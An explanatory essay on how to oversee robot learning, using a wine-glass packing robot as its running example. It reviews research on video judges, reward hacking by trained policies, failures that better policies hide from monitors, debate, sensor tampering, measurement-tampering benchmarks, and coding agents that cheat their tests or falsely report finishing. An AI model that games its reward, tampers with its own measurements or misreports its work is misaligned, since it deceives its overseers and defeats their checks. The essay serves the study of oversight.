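A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second during a two-minute packing job produces 120,000 numbers per carton. Nobody would read them all, but software can mark sudden dips and show the readings from the fifth of a second around each one.

Suppose it marks 90% of the cartons that hold a cracked glass and 2% of the others. If 20 out of 1,000 cartons hold a cracked glass, it marks 18 of those and about 20 of the rest. Someone who opens the 38 marked cartons finds a crack in nearly half and misses two cracked glasses.

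To decide how large a dip in force should count as a sign of cracking, engineers need force records from glasses they know cracked. They could crack some on purpose, but a machine that crushes fifty glasses in the same way may produce larger dips than the robot's accidental cracks. The display also can't show damage that the fingertips don't detect, such as a chip from the closing lid.

The touch-display experiments suggest that people can use signals like this, but the participants were controlling a robot, not judging its work.

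### Video judges and the failures they miss

Many robotics teams already use vision-language models as judges. The verdicts rank policies, filter training data or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

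Ordinary accuracy would be misleading for the glasses, because a judge that accepts every carton is right 98% of the time. If a video judge catches 30% of the cracked glasses and never rejects a sound carton, its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. That would be higher than any of the 13 judges scored on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact.

| Attempts | Best judge | Average judge |
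|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks with staged mistakes | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Stacking, inserting, clipping and folding | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Assembly with precise contact | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Navasardyan and colleagues also read through some of the errors, without counting them by type. The judges usually detected when the robot handled the wrong object, but usually missed a slipped grasp or a gripper that closed on nothing. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success". The model the researchers studied most closely gave longer reasoning for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

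Simple remedies helped a little. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points. Four of the sources included force or sound recordings, but no judge received them, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would do better with the force recordings.

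That comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, but *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on images of a simulated arm placing a cube. Each model judged whether the task had succeeded and, separately, whether the gripper still held the cube, which would rule out success. The answer about the gripper had almost no effect on the success verdicts of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but it did affect those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

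### Training a judge on robot failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two models specifically to score a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. On 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked, the larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini was nearly as accurate, with an average error of 0.69.

In the FailBench comparison, however, that specialist scored 0.62, while the general model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.68. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialists with their starting models, and all five did slightly or clearly worse. A judge's score on data similar to its training data is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in a new factory.

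Part of the reason may be how Lee and colleagues obtained examples of failure. Robot datasets consist largely of successes, so the team made most of its failure examples by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting the video short, and neither method could produce footage of a cracked glass.

They also used the larger model as the reward for training a real robot arm, with 20 test trials per task.

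| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The specialist was clearly useful. It is less certain that it was worse than a human judge, because two equally good policies would show a gap as large as 75% versus 50% about one time in seven. But both tasks have results that anyone can see on camera.

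### When the judge's verdict is the reward

A robot can learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned judge as well as those of a human evaluator. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, training failed mainly because robots found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. The judges also missed brief events and misjudged objects when their view was incomplete. A hairline crack under a robot's finger poses both problems, because it forms quickly and the finger blocks the view.

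A judge's overall error rate doesn't show how much harm its errors will do. Guan and colleagues trained a simulated arm to put a cube in a tray using only the attempts that a judge accepted. For comparison, they let through as many failures in each round as the judge had, but chose them at random. In one setting, the arm trained with the judge's errors left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of attempts, compared with 1.2% for the arm trained with random errors. The judge's errors were clearly more harmful in four of eight settings.

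For the glasses, it therefore matters which 30% of cracks the judge catches. If it catches cracks at the rim but misses those at the stem, training on its verdicts could teach the robot to squeeze glasses by the stem.

A robot can also develop new faults as it gets better at a task. *CriticHack* (Guan et al., 2026) reports that as simulated robots trained on visual rewards, they succeeded more often but also handled the wrong object more often.

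In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) conclude from their survey that a learned judge can't detect what its inputs omit, such as excessive force or a person helping off camera, so evaluation needs extra sensors and a log of human interventions. They also conclude that a judge that supplied the reward shouldn't grade the finished policy, because training may have exploited the judge's errors, for example by teaching a robot to make a cup look clean without cleaning it. They recommend grading the policy with an independent judge, different sensors or human checks of a sample, and reporting false acceptances separately for each type of failure.

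The packing robot needs this separation too. If its video judge rejects fewer cartons after training, the robot may be cracking fewer glasses, or it may be cracking them where the judge doesn't detect it.

### Better robots can be harder to monitor

A judge can catch a smaller share of failures even if it played no part in training. In their main experiment, Guan and colleagues trained the arm only on attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and recorded the judge's verdicts without using them. They focused on "hovers", attempts that end with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray floor.

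| | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepts | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The trained robot fooled the judge less often overall, but the judge missed a larger share of the remaining hovers. More of those were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube from a low camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim but 148 of 160 below it.

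A likely reason is that the robot learned to lower the cube further before letting go, and it used the same height setting when it failed to let go. More than half of the rise from 31% to 50% also appeared when the team refitted the policy's settings to all its attempts, successful or not. The result comes from one judge and one camera view in simulation, and a neural-network policy might not behave this way.

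Suppose the same thing happens with the glasses. Training cuts the number of cracked glasses from 20 to 5 per 1,000 cartons, but the remaining cracks are harder to see, so the judge catches 10% of them instead of 30%. The number of cracked glasses that pass falls from 14 to 4.5, and the number rejected falls from 6 to 0.5. Anyone counting only rejections would think the robot was cracking a twelfth as many glasses as before, when it was cracking a quarter as many.

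Making the judge stricter is a risky remedy. In another of Guan and colleagues' experiments, a stricter threshold cut the trained robot's success rate from 91.4% to 72.8% because it discarded most of the good examples along with the bad. Adding a second camera view worked better, raising the success rate from 75.6% to 94.0% in the setting where the ordinary judge had done worst.

### Splitting the job into steps

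Some proposals divide a task that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge. Packing a glass could become five steps: grasp it, lift it, lower it into its slot, let go and close the lid.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that uses this structure to run real robots on long tasks. An AI agent calls the robot's skills one at a time, as a program calls functions. After each skill, the system checks whether it worked and, if not, diagnoses why. This helps the robot recover from failed steps, but because the system does the checking, Thea's success doesn't show that people can supervise a robot this way.

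In the glasses task, a camera could confirm all five steps, seeing the glass in the gripper, then in its slot, and the lid shut, and still miss the crack. Splitting the task into steps helps only if somebody adds a check such as "the force never dipped", which requires already knowing that a dip matters. The split can then help a lot, because a dip while the robot lowers a glass means something different from a dip as it lets go.

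More checks can also create false confidence. Suppose three checks each miss 70% of cracked glasses. If their errors were independent, all three would miss a crack 34% of the time, and about 7 of the 20 cracked glasses would pass. But if all three use the same camera and miss the same hidden cracks, 14 would pass, as many as with one check.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider combining correlated evidence a major unsolved problem for scalable oversight. They discuss AI systems that do safety research, where many results may share a hidden assumption. The correlations are easier to find for a robot, because an engineer can list which checks depend on which sensor.

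### Letting two models argue

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which one is right. Debate is meant to make lying a losing strategy because the opponent can expose the lie.

One model's argument might be that a glass cracked 71.3 seconds into the job, because the force dipped then. The other model's rebuttal might be that the force dipped because the robot was letting go of the glass. The person can then check a fifth of a second of the force record against the video instead of searching through two minutes of readings.

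Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to measure whether such a method rewards honesty. Let p_true be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when a model argues for it, and p_false the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when a model argues for that instead. The advantage of honesty is

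log p_true − log p_false

If a person with a single adviser believes a true report of a crack with probability 0.8 and a false all-clear with probability 0.6, the advantage is 0.29. In a debate between equally able models that argue at the same time, the judge hears both sides whichever model is lying, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the advantage is 1.39.

The researchers tested this on 100 school-level maths problems, with a small language model as the judge. Some of the arguing models had a calculator, but the judge never did. Debate gave honesty a larger advantage than any other method. Letting the judge question a single adviser was worse than letting it decide alone, apparently because the conversation made the judge easier to mislead. The models lied only because the researchers told them to, so the results depend on how well the models imitate a dishonest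 system.

Unlike a maths problem, a force record may not contain everything needed to reach an answer. If the debate comes down to whether a small dip was a crack or a slip, and neither model can produce further evidence, the person is back to guessing. Both models may also miss the same thing, especially if they are copies of one another.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones and found that the large models often outperformed the smaller ones, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers hope that a capable model will learn the intended task from the labels without copying all their errors.

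Suppose people label 1,000 cartons from video. Twenty are cracked, but people label only 6 of those "cracked" and the other 14 "intact". A model then learns to predict these labels from the force records alone. If every crack produces the same kind of dip in the record, and nothing else does, the training data contains 20 records with dips, 30% of them labelled "cracked", and 980 without dips, none of them labelled "cracked".

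The model should therefore learn to assign a 30% chance of the label "cracked" to any record with a dip. With the usual cutoff of 50% it would flag nothing, but with a cutoff of 10% it would flag all 20, including cracks that the people who taught it couldn't see.

If the model also receives the video, it can do worse. It may learn that people mark a carton "cracked" when the glass visibly jerks, and reproduce their labels perfectly, including the 14 mistakes. So when people's mistakes depend on what the camera shows, withholding the video can keep the model from learning them. This argument is only theoretical. In practice, the method needs many more than six correct labels, and it fails if hidden cracks produce weaker dips than visible ones.

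Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly test the model on questions people can't answer, so someone has to predict how it will generalise. In the wine glass task, however, people can test the model by opening the box.

### Opening some of the cartons

Return to the video judge that catches 30% of the 20 cracked glasses. It rejects 6 cartons and accepts 994, of which 14 hold a cracked glass. If someone opens 100 accepted cartons at random, they should find

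100 × 14/994 ≈ 1.4

cracked glasses. They will find none about 22% of the time, and even a typical inspection leaves 12 or 13 cracked glasses on their way to customers. Random inspection is therefore a poor way to clean up a shipment.

It is much more useful for measuring the judge, but it also needs a large sample for that. A hundred sound cartons in a row would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% are bad, by the same arithmetic as for miles driven without a crash. There could still be 29 cracked glasses among the 994. Showing that fewer than 0.5% are bad takes about 600 sound cartons.

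Inspectors can get more from their time by opening the 38 cartons that the force display marks, which should yield 18 cracked glasses, and another 62 picked at random from the rest. The random cartons will usually all be fine, but opening them is the only way to discover a kind of crack that the software doesn't mark.

Inspection results can also serve as a reward. If the intended penalty for a cracked glass is 1 point and inspectors open one carton in ten, deducting 10 points for each crack they find makes the average penalty correct. But the robot would receive only about two penalties per 1,000 cartons, so it would learn slowly. Inspectors must also choose cartons at random, and only after they are shut. If they opened every tenth carton and the policy could keep count, training could teach it to handle only those cartons gently.

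### If the robot can affect its own sensors

The force record helps only while it is accurate, and the robot's movements can make it inaccurate. Suppose the fingertip sensor resets its zero before each grasp, and the reward penalises any reading above 10 newtons. If the fingers are already pressing on the glass with 4 newtons during the reset, a 12-newton squeeze reads as 8. A policy that touches the glass before the reset can then grip too hard without a penalty, and training would reinforce the habit. Like the simulated hand that only seemed to grasp, the policy can do this without any notion of deceiving someone.

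The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, explored an extreme version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). An AI system operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond, and people check on the diamond by camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Training the system to keep the footage looking right would reward it equally whether the camera showed the real diamond or the picture.

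Suppose the system's internal predictions represent the theft, and people want to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" truthfully. It could learn to report either what it predicts has happened or what a person watching the footage would believe. The two strategies give the same answer whenever the person is right, but a person fooled by the footage will mark the truthful answer wrong. More labels of the same kind therefore can't teach the system to be truthful.

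A model with access to the packing robot's internal state could have the same problem. When asked whether a glass is cracked, it might learn to answer based on what the force display will show the inspector.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into tests for existing models. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so they indicate a good outcome that didn't happen. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short computer program, and three measurements check its shine, hardness and whether its description includes a diamond. In one example, the code removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock and rewrites the functions that report the other two properties, so all three measurements look right.

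A detector learns from a trusted set of programs, in which the measurements are always correct, and a larger untrusted set without correct labels. It must then tell real diamonds from fakes when every measurement is positive. The score is the chance that it rates a random real case above a random fake one. The methods the researchers tried beat simple baselines on most datasets but left considerable room for improvement. The tests used only text and code, and the researchers built the tampering into the examples instead of training a model to tamper.

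Engineers could also build a trusted set for the packing robot by using extra sensors to record the cartons it packs while it is still imitating human demonstrations. Roger and colleagues suggest that people can understand a system's behaviour at this stage, before reinforcement learning makes it harder to follow. The engineers could then look for later cartons whose readings are just as good but have a different cause, such as contact while the sensor resets.

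There is good evidence that software agents interfere with their own tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. Because these tasks could not be passed honestly, the rates on ordinary work should be much lower.

A robot's engineers have some advantages over the vault's owners. They can reset the sensor only when the gripper is empty and keep that command out of the policy's reach. They can also put a microphone in the packing table to listen for the crack. But if the microphone also feeds into the reward, training will favour any behaviour that gets past both instruments, such as cracking glasses while a noisy conveyor is running. The engineers should therefore keep at least one source of evidence out of training.

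The biggest advantage is that anyone can open a carton and check the glasses. The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that would work even when people had no way to discover the truth, and most robot tasks are easier than that. They become more like the vault problem when damage takes a long time to appear. If a squeezed glass looked perfect but broke after fifty washes, opening the carton would not reveal the damage. The first reliable labels would be customers' complaints, and by then the robot would have packed thousands more glasses.
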